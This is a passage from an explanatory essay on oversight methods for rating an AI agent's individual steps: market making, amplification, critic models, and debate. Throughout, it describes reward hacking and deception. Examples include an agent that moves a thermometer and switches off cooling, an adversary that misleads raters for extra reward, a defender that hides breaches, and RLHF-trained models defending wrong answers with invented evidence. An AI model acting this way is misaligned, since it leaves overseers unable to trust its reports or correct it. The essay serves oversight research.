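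Traders can also profit from false alarms. A trader could sell Plan B contracts at $10 and then persuade the panel that chilled soil damages roots. If the panel gives Plan B a 4, she gains $6 per contract. The remedy works only if other traders can profit by correcting her before the panel decides.

### Market making

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) turns this incentive into a training method. One model, the forecaster, predicts what a person will think about a question at the end of the procedure. A second model, the adversary, writes an argument to move the person as far as possible from that prediction. The forecaster updates its prediction to account for the argument, and the process repeats until the prediction stops changing. Training penalises the forecaster for how far its predictions are from the person's final view and rewards the adversary for how far each argument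 shifts the prediction. The designers then discard the adversary and use only the forecaster.

Hubinger derived the idea from a trader who can influence the event she bets on. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if the event happens costs $p$, and the opposite contract costs $1-p$. If the trader can change the event's probability to $q$, betting a small budget $b$ on the right side brings an expected profit of

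$$b\left(\frac{q}{p}-1\right)\ \text{if } q>p,\qquad b\left(\frac{1-q}{1-p}-1\right)\ \text{if } q<p$$

Either way, the profit grows with the distance between $q$ and $p$. So if the price stays stable even though traders have this power, it should already reflect the effect of anything they could do. If traders are betting on a person's opinion and can influence it with arguments, the stable price predicts her opinion after she has heard all the arguments that could change it.

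For the greenhouse, the question might be whether the grower would endorse moving the thermometer once she had heard everything relevant. The forecaster starts at 0.7 because the records will look good. The adversary explains that the agent will switch off the cooling and the plants will die, and the forecast drops to 0.05. After enough training, the forecaster should give 0.05 before hearing the argument. It then predicts what the grower would endorse after full consideration, and each prediction takes little compute. Hubinger proposed the method for answering questions, and its use for rating steps is an extension.

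The adversary must care only about how far its next argument shifts the forecast. If it maximizes its total reward instead, it can first mislead the grower, raising the forecast from 0.7 to 0.95, and then tell her the truth, lowering it to 0.05. The two shifts earn it 0.25 + 0.90 = 1.15, while telling the truth from the start would earn 0.65. Hubinger acknowledges that the method requires this myopia, and suggests training the models against signs of longer-term planning. He also acknowledges that false arguments may convince people more than true ones. To counter this, he would let each new argument draw on questioning and inspecting the adversary as it was when it made the earlier arguments, so that it can earn reward by exposing its own lies.

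*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market making to groups of language models and presents it as a potentially robust alternative to debate. The method relies on an equilibrium of incentives rather than a contest of persuasion. It also allows for agents that cannot see past information, which is meant to prevent long-term scheming. This restriction would make it harder for an adversary to prepare a deception over several rounds, but the adversary in Hubinger's version would still use persuasion, because it is rewarded for changing someone's mind.

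In the comments on Hubinger's proposal, a reader raised the problem of questions that take too many arguments to settle. Suppose someone has to estimate how many of 1,000 coins show heads, and the correct count is 620. She can check only the coins the adversary reveals, and she counts half of the others as heads. If the adversary has time to reveal only ten coins, chosen at random, she will estimate about 501. A well-trained forecaster will predict 501, even if it has the correct count.

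Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the forecaster's answers to smaller questions. To add up a long list of numbers, it could quote the forecaster's totals for the two halves, and the person would only have to add those. If the forecaster is right about all shorter lists, it will also be right about this one. The reader objected that the person would be trusting answers she could not check, and that those answers might support each other in a circle. A forecaster might justify "8 − 5 = 2" by claiming that 2 + 5 = 8, then justify "2 + 5 = 8" by claiming that 8 − 5 = 2. Lists avoid this because each half is shorter than the whole, but what would count as a smaller question is much less clear when the grower asks about a thermometer in a shed.

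## Breaking the judgment into smaller questions

A rater who wants to divide the question "Is this step good?" has to decide how, because it doesn't split neatly into halves like a list of numbers. She can write several subquestions, give each to an assistant, and combine the answers into a score. The assistants may be people or copies of a language model, and each has to understand only a small part of the task.

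### A coding step, two levels down

In this invented example, an online shop loads slowly. An agent proposes to store each product's price for an hour instead of fetching it from the database for every page. The rater runs the shop but can't read code. Unaided, she would give the step 8 out of 10, because faster pages sound good. Before she scores it, she asks her assistants three questions:

1. Will the change make the pages load faster?
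2. Will customers still pay the right prices?
3. Does the change do anything besides storing prices?

The assistant who gets the second question can't answer it at a glance either, so he splits it again:

- Which pages will use the stored prices? (All of them, including the checkout.)
- How often do prices change? (Several times a day.)
- Does the code delete a stored price when the real one changes? (No.)

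Answering each question requires checking a few lines of code or one table, and no single answer is alarming. Together, the answers mean that the shop may charge customers an old price for up to an hour. The assistant reports this, and the rater lowers her score to 3.

She never waited for a customer to complain, so her score meets MONA's requirement that it not depend on observed consequences. But if she had asked how much revenue the change would bring in, an accurate answer would have worked like the price in a prediction market, with the same dangers. The questions she asks therefore determine how much a divided judgment depends on outcomes.

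*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) applies the idea to the larger question of which of two public transit system designs is better. An AI could imitate people's judgments, but those may be far from optimal, and learning from results would mean waiting about ten years. So Christiano et al. split the question into usefulness, cost and risks. They split usefulness further into the needs each design serves, its likely capacity, and its general performance, including how often delays will occur. The person who combines the answers still has to make value judgments, such as which risks a city should accept.

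### Iterated amplification

Christiano and colleagues turn this kind of teamwork into a training method called iterated amplification. Let $H$ be a human expert, $X$ the agent in training, and $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ the expert working with several copies of the agent. Training repeats the following cycle.

1. The expert receives a question and asks $X$ a series of subquestions. After reading the answers, she writes her own answer to the original question.
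2. A second model learns to imitate the expert's part, so that she doesn't have to be present for every question.
3. This model and copies of $X$ answer many more questions together.
4. $X$ learns to give the same answers directly, without subquestions.

At first $X$ answers at random, and the expert can only answer questions she could have answered alone. Once $X$ has learned those, she can use its help to answer slightly harder questions, which $X$ learns next. For this to work, the team only has to be a little better than a single copy of $X$.

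AlphaGo Zero learned in a similar way, from a search that used its own network. But that search could also use the rules of Go to determine who had won. Iterated amplification has no such external reward, so its goal comes only from how the expert divides questions and combines answers.

The agent can learn from the team in two ways. In the cycle above it learns by imitation, which means that it copies the team's answer. It can also learn by approval, in which case it proposes an answer $A$ to a question $Q$ and the team scores it. If $S_n(Q,A)$ is the score from a team that uses the current agent $X_n$, the next agent aims for

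$$X_{n+1}(Q)=\arg\max_{A}\,S_n(Q,A)$$

This is the form that MONA needs, with the team as the rater and a step of the task as $A$.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, compares what imitation and approval lead to. Perfect imitation leads to an enormous tree of people consulting other people, which Christiano calls HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"). Approval leads to a tree that alternates between people and models, with each model optimizing for the approval of the person who scores it. Such models may find ideas that nobody in the purely human tree would have had. They may also produce convincing ideas that turn out to be useless, and if that takes a long time to show, approval will look better than it is. Hubinger therefore thinks it is much harder to guarantee the safety of the second tree.

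He mentions a compromise in which the person decides what she would have answered before she sees the model's answer, then scores the model by how close its answer is to hers. That leads back to the human tree, but it loses the benefit of her being able to recognise a good idea she could not have produced.

### Five tasks with known answers

Christiano and colleagues tested imitation on five small computing problems. In one, the agent receives a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to find where an item ends up after $k$ shuffles. The team's method of splitting the question is

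$$\sigma^{2k}(x)=\sigma^{k}\big(\sigma^{k}(x)\big),\qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x)=\sigma\big(\sigma^{k}(\sigma^{k}(x))\big)$$

where $\sigma(x)$ is the new position of the item at $x$ after one shuffle. For 13 shuffles, the expert first asks where the item is after 6. She then asks where an item at that position would be after 6 more, and looks up the last shuffle herself. The other problems included finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points and working out the value of a variable after a chain of 64 definitions.

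A simple program took the expert's place and supplied between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to divide and combine questions, depending on the problem. For comparison, the team trained the same kind of agent directly on tens of millions of correct answers. Iterated amplification learned all five tasks with at most a modest slowdown and used about twice as much computation per question.

So an agent can learn to solve problems from a teacher who only knows how to break them up. The team chose problems that a program can divide perfectly, so they acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show whether people can break up interesting problems. The agent also learned by copying, so nothing in the set-up rewarded it for misleading its teacher.

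### Summaries for raters who had not read the book

OpenAI tried approval on a messier task. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise novels averaging over 100,000 words. The model could take in only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at a time, and paying people to read every book would have made each piece of training data more than 50 times as expensive.

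A fixed program therefore cut each book into about 200 passages of some 600 tokens. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. After the passage summaries, this usually took three more rounds. People wrote example summaries for the model to imitate. They also compared pairs of its summaries, and these comparisons were used to train a reward model to predict their choices.

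This setup resembles MONA in two ways. First, the raters judged each summary only against the text it summarized, which was either a passage or a set of shorter summaries. Second, each summary was a separate episode, so the reward for the book's summary was not passed back to the summaries of its passages.

To test the result, Wu and colleagues had two people read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020, write a summary, and rate the models' summaries from 1 to 7. The best model scored 6 on more than 5% of its summaries and 5 on more than 15%. On average, its summaries were significantly worse than the human-written ones, and the model's summaries often read like lists of events.

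The study also compared imitation with approval for summaries of single passages. A smaller model trained on 10,000 examples and 10,000 comparisons did significantly better than one trained to copy 20,000 examples, even though making a comparison took people only a third as long as writing an example. This supports using approval, at least where the rater can see everything she needs.

At higher levels, the rater could not check summaries against the original text. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw only that passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". A rater at the next level who sees this summary has no reason to doubt the proposal, and would mark down a summary that left it out. Whole-book summaries were rated lower than those for any of the separate tasks, because errors added up from one level to the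 next.

Information can also be lost when no one makes a mistake. Wu and colleagues describe resentment that builds up through small details across a book. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so the summary of the book omits one of its main themes. They would have preferred to let raters use the lower-level summaries as a guide and check the original text when something seemed odd, but the models could not take in enough text and the task would have been harder for the raters. Language models can now read a whole novel at once, which removes the first obstacle. The same arrangement would suit the shopkeeper, whose assistants could open any file when two answers are inconsistent.

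### Judges who saw one step of an argument

Nobody in those two tests was trying to mislead a rater. The research organisation Ought came closer to that situation in experiments with human participants. It was studying factored cognition, its name for answering hard questions through small pieces of work by people who don't know the big picture (Ought, 2018). Its first experiments were seven one-hour sessions with 7 to 10 participants each, mostly on reading comprehension questions from a college entrance exam. Ought (2018) called them exploratory and did not count them as substantial evidence either way. In later experiments, described in Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to supervise experts who had read a whole text.

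Ought's (2020) most informative experiment used film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then argued for the claim, whether it was true or false, using subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw a single step, such as one subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely its claim was to be true. At least four people judged each step, and the method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

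The results cover 49 arguments, 24 of them for true claims, and 2,722 judgments. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted.

| What the judges could see | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| The claim with quotations | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Subclaims and quotations, one step per judge | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

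In the last row, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. But Ought chose the rules for combining judgments separately for each row, after seeing the data, and the figures depend heavily on those rules. Taking the median judgment for each step and requiring more than 75% lowers precision to 0.60 and recall to 0.25. The data also don't show whether the two-level arguments really did better than plain quotations.

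Recall is low partly because wrongful rejections compound across steps. If judges wrongly reject each sound step independently with probability $e$, a sound argument of $n$ steps passes with probability $(1-e)^n$. With $e=0.1$, that is 59% for 5 steps and about 0.5% for 50. A rater who requires every part to pass will therefore reject most good but complicated steps unless her assistants are very accurate, and these rejections lower the approval ceiling again.

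The false claims that were accepted are more worrying. There were nine under a more lenient rule, and in eight of them the judges overlooked that essential evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were about the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading. Together they seemed to support the claim, but the reviewer was pleased about the film's artistic take on history. The opposing expert could only add quotations, which couldn't show that evidence was missing.

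In another case, an expert claimed that a film was about high-school activists and quoted the words "kids" and "brats". The reviewer used those words to mean immature adults, which was clear from remarks throughout the review but not from any short extract.

Ought suggested letting the opposing expert write explanations and making each step simpler, but did not test either change. According to *Automating reasoning about the future at Ought*, the organisation had ended the experiments by the end of 2019 and went on to build a forecasting tool. Language models can now make such judgments far more cheaply than Ought's participants could. But if one model answers all the questions, it may make the same mistake each time, so asking four copies of it is less useful than asking four people. A model from the same family as the agent may also miss the same errors as the agent.

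### Knowledge that no question reaches

All these methods assume that someone can explain why a step is good. Christiano doubted this in an online discussion of how to design rewards. He imagined an action that works well in practice for reasons that are very hard to discover. An agent trained on a great deal of data may have picked up the pattern, because training strengthens whatever helps it choose well. The rater's assistants have to reach the same conclusion by reasoning, and may never do so. Christiano uses the term informed oversight for the problem of ensuring that the rater knows everything relevant that the agent knows.

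A commenter proposed that the rater give a low score to any action she doesn't understand. Christiano replied that the agent would have no reason to use some of its most valuable knowledge, and that developers with fewer scruples would build more competitive systems. More capable assistants might not solve this, because by the time they understood one such action, a stronger agent would know of subtler ones.

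The commenter then suggested that the agent explain itself. Christiano saw two difficulties. The rater sometimes needs to hear why an action is bad, so someone must have an incentive to tell her. An agent's knowledge may also rest on complicated regularities in its training data, which no hint would convey.

Christiano thought that letting the rater rely on evidence that such actions have worked would allow hacks again. He described an AI that defends a computer network and earns a high reward whenever its owner sees no sign of an attack. The AI may learn to disable whatever would have revealed an attack, so the owner's records would show a successful defense even though the network had been breached.

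This matters for MONA even if nobody waits to see the result of the current action. Christiano pointed out that people often approve of an action because similar ones turned out well, and that this kind of reasoning is too useful to forbid. Suppose the greenhouse's old records show excellent readings and low bills on days when someone moved the thermometer. An assistant who consults them will report that moving the thermometer has worked well. The theorem behind MONA still applies because the score doesn't depend on today's outcome, but the score does depend on the outcomes of earlier hacks.

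It is hard to say how much useful knowledge is out of reach in this way. If the pattern behind Plan B were simple (chilled soil saves cooling on dry days, for example), an assistant could find it in the same data once someone asked. The harder case is a pattern that, like the resentment in the novel, shows only when thousands of faint clues are taken together. A copy of the agent might well answer that the step is good, since it has learned from the same clues, but the rater would then be trusting the agent's own hunch.

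Even a well-informed rater has to be affordable. If rating a step costs $c$ times as much as taking it, and the rater scores a fraction $f$ of the steps, the total cost rises by a factor of

$$1+cf$$

Christiano thought a rater ten times as expensive as the agent would be acceptable if she scored fewer than one step in ten, which would at most double the total cost. He considered this increase small compared with what developers would lose by giving up reinforcement learning. But dividing questions makes $c$ grow quickly. If every question splits into three, two levels of splitting require 13 answers and five levels require 364.

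### Yudkowsky's challenge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questioned whether small pieces of work can add up to a deep insight. In a 2018 exchange with Christiano, he imagined agents who each work for one day, long enough to get from arithmetic to algebra. He asked how a long series of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that requires a solid understanding of calculus. He argued that they might succeed by following rules that amount to running a much smarter program, but then none of them would understand what the program was doing, and they could not steer it, however good their intentions.

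Yudkowsky compared this to the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment of a man who follows rules for answering messages in Chinese without understanding a word. Yudkowsky argued that the whole system can understand Chinese even though the man does not, and that a system of well-meaning parts can likewise pursue something none of them would want.

Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. He argued that systems go wrong because of specific optimization pressures. He hoped to start with weak agents free of such pressures, combine them in ways that add none, and repeat. He thought he and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about how well thinking can be divided, and he wanted to settle this with experiments on simple tasks.

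Yudkowsky also doubted the comparison with AlphaGo, because a network trained only on its own outputs after more computation has no game result to correct it. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than a person with unlimited time to think, but he expected that people would eventually reach good enough answers.

The part of the exchange that matters most for MONA is about hidden behavior that the rater didn't ask for. A rater can easily test that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but not that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending phone signals. Yudkowsky liked the idea of imitation because a perfect copy of a decent person would add nothing that the person would not. But he thought an agent trained on approval would by default learn to manipulate its raters if it were much smarter than they were.

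Christiano considered perfect imitation unrealistic. He relied on informed oversight to detect the extras, and on methods for finding the situations in which an agent behaves worst. He said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

MONA rewards approval, so Yudkowsky's worry applies to every step the rater judges. None of the three tests settles the dispute, because none required anyone to come up with a new concept. His example is also somewhat weaker now, because today's language models already know calculus. But when assistants know more than the rater, she has to take more on trust.

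### Harms that fall between the questions

Small questions protect the people who answer them from manipulation, because an assistant who reads only one subclaim can't be won over by a long, clever speech. Christiano considered an extreme version of this. He guessed that a person who could receive only $10^8$ different messages would probably be safe from manipulation, and that $10^{30}$ would probably be too many. Two words from a vocabulary of 10,000 make $10^8$ combinations. Designers could in principle check how the person responds to each one, but someone who sees only two words at a time can make little use of common sense.

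A narrow view also hides any harm that lies in a combination. Suppose a large code change has 20 parts and does damage only through two of them together. An assistant who reads 5 parts at random sees both with probability

$$\frac{5\cdot 4}{20\cdot 19}\approx 5\%$$

With twenty such assistants, the chance that at least one sees both parts is 66%. If the damage takes three parts, the chance that at least one sees all three falls to about 16%. An assistant that sees every part may still miss the damage, just as the judges of the film reviews missed the gap with all the subclaims in front of them.

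Training makes this worse. An agent that earns approval for passing every question will tend to learn which harms the questions miss, and a change that causes one of those harms scores as well as a harmless change. Exploiting these gaps is a single-step hack, so MONA doesn't prevent it. The gaps are easy to find if the questions are always the same, so it helps to vary the questions and who sees which parts. A dishonest assistant can also split a false answer into such small parts that nobody can find the flaw, a problem known in debate research as obfuscated arguments.

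The invented greenhouse plans show how much depends on what the grower asks. Her assistants answer every question truthfully.

| What the grower asks about each opening step | Plan A | Plan B | Plan H | Training picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; she rates the step unaided | 6 | 4 | 3 | A |
| Does this step harm the plants, use power or break a rule? | 6 | 7 | 7 | B or H |
| What will the readings and the bill be at the end of the day? | 6 | 10 | 12 | H |
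| How does it save power, and could we still tell if the plants got too hot? | 6 | 10 | 0 | B |

The second row shows a harm that none of the smaller questions catches. Carrying a thermometer into a shed hurts no plant, uses no power and breaks no rule, so the grower's rating of Plan H rises from 3 to 7. The answers remove the vague suspicion that had protected the grower when rating without help. Plan B also rises to 7, so the result depends on which plan the agent tries first. In the third row, the assistants act as forecasters and reveal the high reward without explaining the reason for it.

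The questions in the last row don't require a forecast. One assistant explains that chilled soil keeps the greenhouse cool, which counts in favor of Plan B. Another finds that the thermometer will measure the shed from now on, and a third finds that nobody has another way to tell how hot the plants are. The grower can lower the step's score to 0 on that basis, even if she never realizes that the agent might switch off the cooling. But she has to think to ask about the thermometer, or hear about it from someone whose job is to look for problems.

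## Model-written critiques for human raters

A critic is a model that looks for problems in someone else's work. It reads the agent's step and its context, then writes comments such as "from now on the thermometer will measure the shed". The grower reads these before she scores the step. She doesn't have to think of the right question herself, but she still decides how much each problem matters. The critic is shown nothing that happens after the step, so using its comments doesn't break MONA's rule against observed consequences.

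The approach assumes that checking a criticism is easier than finding one. Someone who would not have spotted a bug can often confirm it once a comment points to the line. OpenAI tested this on summaries in 2022 and on code in 2024.

### Learning to criticise by imitation

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model to criticise summaries of one aspect of a short text. The model learned by imitating critiques that people wrote of its summaries, without any reward. It also learned to write summaries, to judge whether a summary has a flaw, and to predict whether people would find a critique helpful.

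In the main experiment, people listed as many flaws in a summary as they could. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model. Those with help found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. They also rated the model's summaries lower, at an average of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6 from people without help.

To check that the extra criticism was sound, the team had writers hide a flaw in some summaries. People with help found it 45% of the time, and people without help 27%. The writers judged 71% of the critiques from people with help valid, close to the 73% for people without it. The largest increase was in critiques of minor flaws, though.

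There is much weaker evidence that model-written critiques improve ratings than that they expose flaws. Saunders and colleagues had first asked people to choose the better of two answers, a kind of judgment that many developers use to train models. They treated the combined choice of five unassisted people as the correct answer. Human-written critiques improved the choices significantly, but model-written critiques brought only a small gain that could have been due to chance. The team dropped this experiment because it needed too much labelling.

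The model also seemed to detect flaws that it left out of its critiques. When the team asked it directly whether a summary was flawed, its answers separated honest from misleading summaries better than its best critiques did. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a process people can follow is still worth improving, even if it performs worse for now than skipping the critiques and training on the model's direct judgments, because nobody has much insight into how that alternative will behave in new situations.

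### Rewarding a critic for approval

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used a reward to train a critic, CriticGPT, from a GPT-4 model.

1. A contractor takes code written by ChatGPT, inserts a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if he had caught it in a review. He also checks that an existing critic misses it in at least one of three attempts.
2. He ranks three model-written critiques of the code together with his own description. His instructions favour critiques that are accurate, complete and concise, and that avoid nitpicks.
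3. A reward model learns to predict these overall rankings.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

Like the agent it criticises, the critic is rewarded for approval, so it might earn reward by convincingly describing a bug that doesn't exist. The inserted bugs reduce this danger because the contractor knows at least one thing that a good critique should mention. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse in the team's automated tests.

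When CriticGPT writes a critique, a search generates 28 candidates and picks the one with the highest value of

$$r_{\text{model}}+\lambda n$$

Here $r_{\text{model}}$ is the reward model's score, $n$ is the number of passages the critique comments on, and $\lambda$ is the weight on length. Suppose the reward model gives 1.0 to a critique with two comments and 0.7 to one with five. With $\lambda=0.05$ the shorter critique has the higher total, 1.10 to 0.95, and with $\lambda=0.2$ the longer one does, 1.7 to 1.4. Longer critiques catch more real bugs but also contain more invented ones. The team did not know which balance was best for training an agent.

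On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those written by other contractors in 63% of cases. The human reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about fifty minutes on each critique. CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs deliberately inserted into code than the human reviewers did, but its critiques included made-up problems and nitpicks far more often.

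The team then let contractors start from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. Contractors working this way wrote more complete critiques than contractors working alone. Their critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's own but included fewer invented problems, mostly because the contractors deleted comments.

In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, a second contractor read the critique and decided in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second contractors decided this for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of reading a critique, since the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

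McAleese and colleagues did not train an agent on ratings from AI-assisted raters. They assumed that catching more bugs leads to better training data, and warned that critic models could introduce consistent new biases.

### Flaws and merits

Both studies measured how well critics expose flaws. Exposing flaws helps the grower with Plan H, whose opening step she might otherwise overrate, but not with Plan B, which she underrates. The ratings in the table are invented.

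| What the grower reads before scoring | Plan A | Plan B | Plan H | Training picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 4 | 3 | A |
| A list of flaws | 5 | 3 | −5 | A |
| A list of flaws and merits | 6 | 9 | −5 | B |

A critic that only finds flaws would point out that opening the roof before dawn lets in insects, which is a real but minor problem. It would have no reason to mention that chilled soil saves a day's cooling. Plan B could still win if Plan A lost over 2 points more for its flaws than Plan B did. But the grower would be choosing Plan B because the usual method looked bad, without understanding what is good about Plan B.

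Invented flaws are also likely to do more harm when the rater is unfamiliar with the step. An experienced programmer can delete a false comment about code she understands. But the grower, who already doubts the plan, may have no way to check a critic's claim that cold soil rots the roots. A critic that raises many false alarms could therefore make the ratings safer but lower the approval ceiling.

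Training a critic to show raters a step's merits would require a counterpart to the inserted bugs. Designers could collect steps that raters first marked down but experts endorsed after long study, and reward the critic when its comments lead raters to see why the experts endorsed them. The designers would also have to include steps like the one in Plan H, or the critic would learn to praise everything.

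### Letting the agent make its own case

The agent often knows best why its step is good, and MONA lets it explain the step to the rater, though this invites single-step hacks. If $e$ is the explanation, training now favours the action

$$\arg\max_{a}\ \max_{e}\ r^{A}(s,a,e)$$

An explanation might get the grower used to moving thermometers, so that she approves something worse next week, but MONA gives the agent no credit for next week's score.

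The inner maximum causes the problem because it gives every action the score it would get with its most persuasive explanation. A true account of the chilled soil might raise Plan B from 4 to 8. Claiming that the shed protects the thermometer from damp might raise Plan H from 3 to 6, which is still below Plan B. But if the agent finds a story that raises Plan H to 9, training reinforces both the story and the move to the shed.

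Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model against a reward meant to reflect human ratings. In one task, a model answered a question about a long text and argued for its answer, and in the other it wrote a program. The team used two different reward models for the questions. For the programs, they imitated hurried human reviewers by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

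They then had people judge the models' work from before and after this training. Readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the text, while programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct.

| Training reward | False positives before | False positives after | All errors before | All errors after |
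|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After training, people's approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, though the models had hardly become more accurate. The trained models defended wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotations and consistent arguments. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the reviewers thought to write.

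A later check undermines part of this result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the training had cut the texts so short that 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models never saw the texts, so the model's reward didn't depend on whether it knew the right answer. The original team told them that the limited information was part of the design, but the original paper doesn't mention it.

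Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both models the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no reward hacking. They did not repeat the tests with people or the training for the other two rows of the table. They also found that about a third of the programming problems had been cut short. They still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

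The original error rates still measure how convincing those particular models became. They are poor evidence that ordinary training has this effect, but better evidence of what happens when a reward depends on an argument nobody checks. A grower who reads her agent's explanation but never looks at the greenhouse would put the agent in a similar position.

In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF increased the share of responses with a perfect evaluator rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In simulated sales conversations, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, unverified claims, vague wording and true but misleading statements. These counts of misleading language don't measure how often raters were misled by it.

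### When people add something to the model

If a model rates better than people do, designers need a reason to keep people in the rating process. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) looked for one at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Human raters judged whether single sentences from Gemini's replies were accurate. An AI rater searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed with the majority.

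The AI rater was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, and the majority vote of several people on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, people scored 71.3% and the AI only 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people changes the overall accuracy by

$$\frac{280}{1918}\,(71.3-60.5)\approx 1.6\ \text{percentage points}$$

which gives 89.3%. The team picked 0.62 because it was among the best thresholds on these same sentences, so the gain may be slightly flattering.

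They then gave people different parts of the AI's work on the uncertain sentences. Search results with quoted evidence raised the average person's accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. This evidence helped when the AI's hidden verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people more when the verdict was right but misled them when it was wrong, so there was no overall gain. With evidence alone and a majority vote, people reached 84.5% on these sentences, which raised the combined accuracy of people and model to 91.3%, higher than that of the model alone or unassisted people.

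In a later round, the same pool of raters had more practice and individually scored 82.7% without help, up from 75.1%. Showing them evidence no longer improved their ratings, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made their ratings less accurate. Dividing the work by confidence still helped, with a combined accuracy of 90.3%.

For step ratings, this suggests that a critic should point to things the grower can inspect, such as the thermometer's new location, and withhold its verdict. Leaving the AI rater to handle the steps it is confident about carries a risk that the study could not show, because nobody was training Gemini against these ratings. An agent under training would be rewarded for steps that the AI rater confidently but wrongly approves, and people would never see those steps. Also sending people a random sample of the confident ratings would at least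 give them a chance to notice these errors.

People may also be more accurate when they judge critiques instead of the original work. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, had 32 annotators work through multiple-choice questions in levels. At the first level someone answers the question, at the second someone compares and criticises two answers, and at the third someone compares two critiques. On high school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for answers to 83% for critiques, 91% for critiques of critiques and 94% one level further. Much of this gain comes from the extra work, since a majority vote among seven plain answers reached 86% with about as much effort as the last level.

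They also had people judge Qwen2.5-72B's output on harder mathematics questions. Alone, people scored 44% and the model scored 63%. People who compared the model's critiques scored 70%, while the critiques were right 62% of the time. When people compared critiques of those critiques, they scored 66%, and their lead over the model shrank to less than 2 points. The scores are consistent with a set of 64 questions, in which case even the larger lead, 70% against 62%, amounts to only five or six questions.

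A critique of a critique can raise a score by correcting a mistaken objection. In the greenhouse example, if the grower marks down Plan B because she fears for the roots, a second comment might explain that the soil warms up again by mid-morning. This only helps with steps that someone has objected to, and the grower still wouldn't learn about the electricity.

### From finished answers to single steps

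In all of these experiments, people judged finished work: complete summaries, short programs, sentences from chatbot replies or answers to exam questions. None of them scored a step in the middle of an agent's task. The nearest case is the rating of tests in MONA's coding experiment, but no person read a critique of those tests. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge this gap, noting that their critic did not handle multiple files or bugs spread across many lines.

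A step in the middle of a task is harder to criticise than code with a bug, because the bug is already there when the critic reads the code, while the step may cause harm only later. The critic therefore has to point to the step's immediate effect. For example, if a step moves the only thermometer near some plants, the critic can point out that there will be no temperature reading there.

Researchers could test this by adapting the inserted-bug method. They would take records of an agent's work, replace some steps with the opening of a fully planned hack, and leave in good steps that raters tend to underrate. People would then score the steps with and without the critic's comments. A useful critic would lower the scores of the planted steps and raise those of the good ones, even after the agent had trained against the assisted ratings. Rewarding a critic only for finding flaws does little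 to encourage comments that raise the scores of good steps, unless someone else is rewarded for answering the critic.

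## Debate over individual steps

Debate gives one model a reason to answer the critic. That model argues that a step is good, another argues that it is bad, and a judge who knows less than either decides. The model supporting Plan B now benefits from telling the grower about the chilled soil, and the model opposing Plan H benefits from asking what a thermometer will measure in a shed.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the following game.

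1. Two models see a question, and each states an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model said the most useful true things.
4. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one model gains, the other loses.

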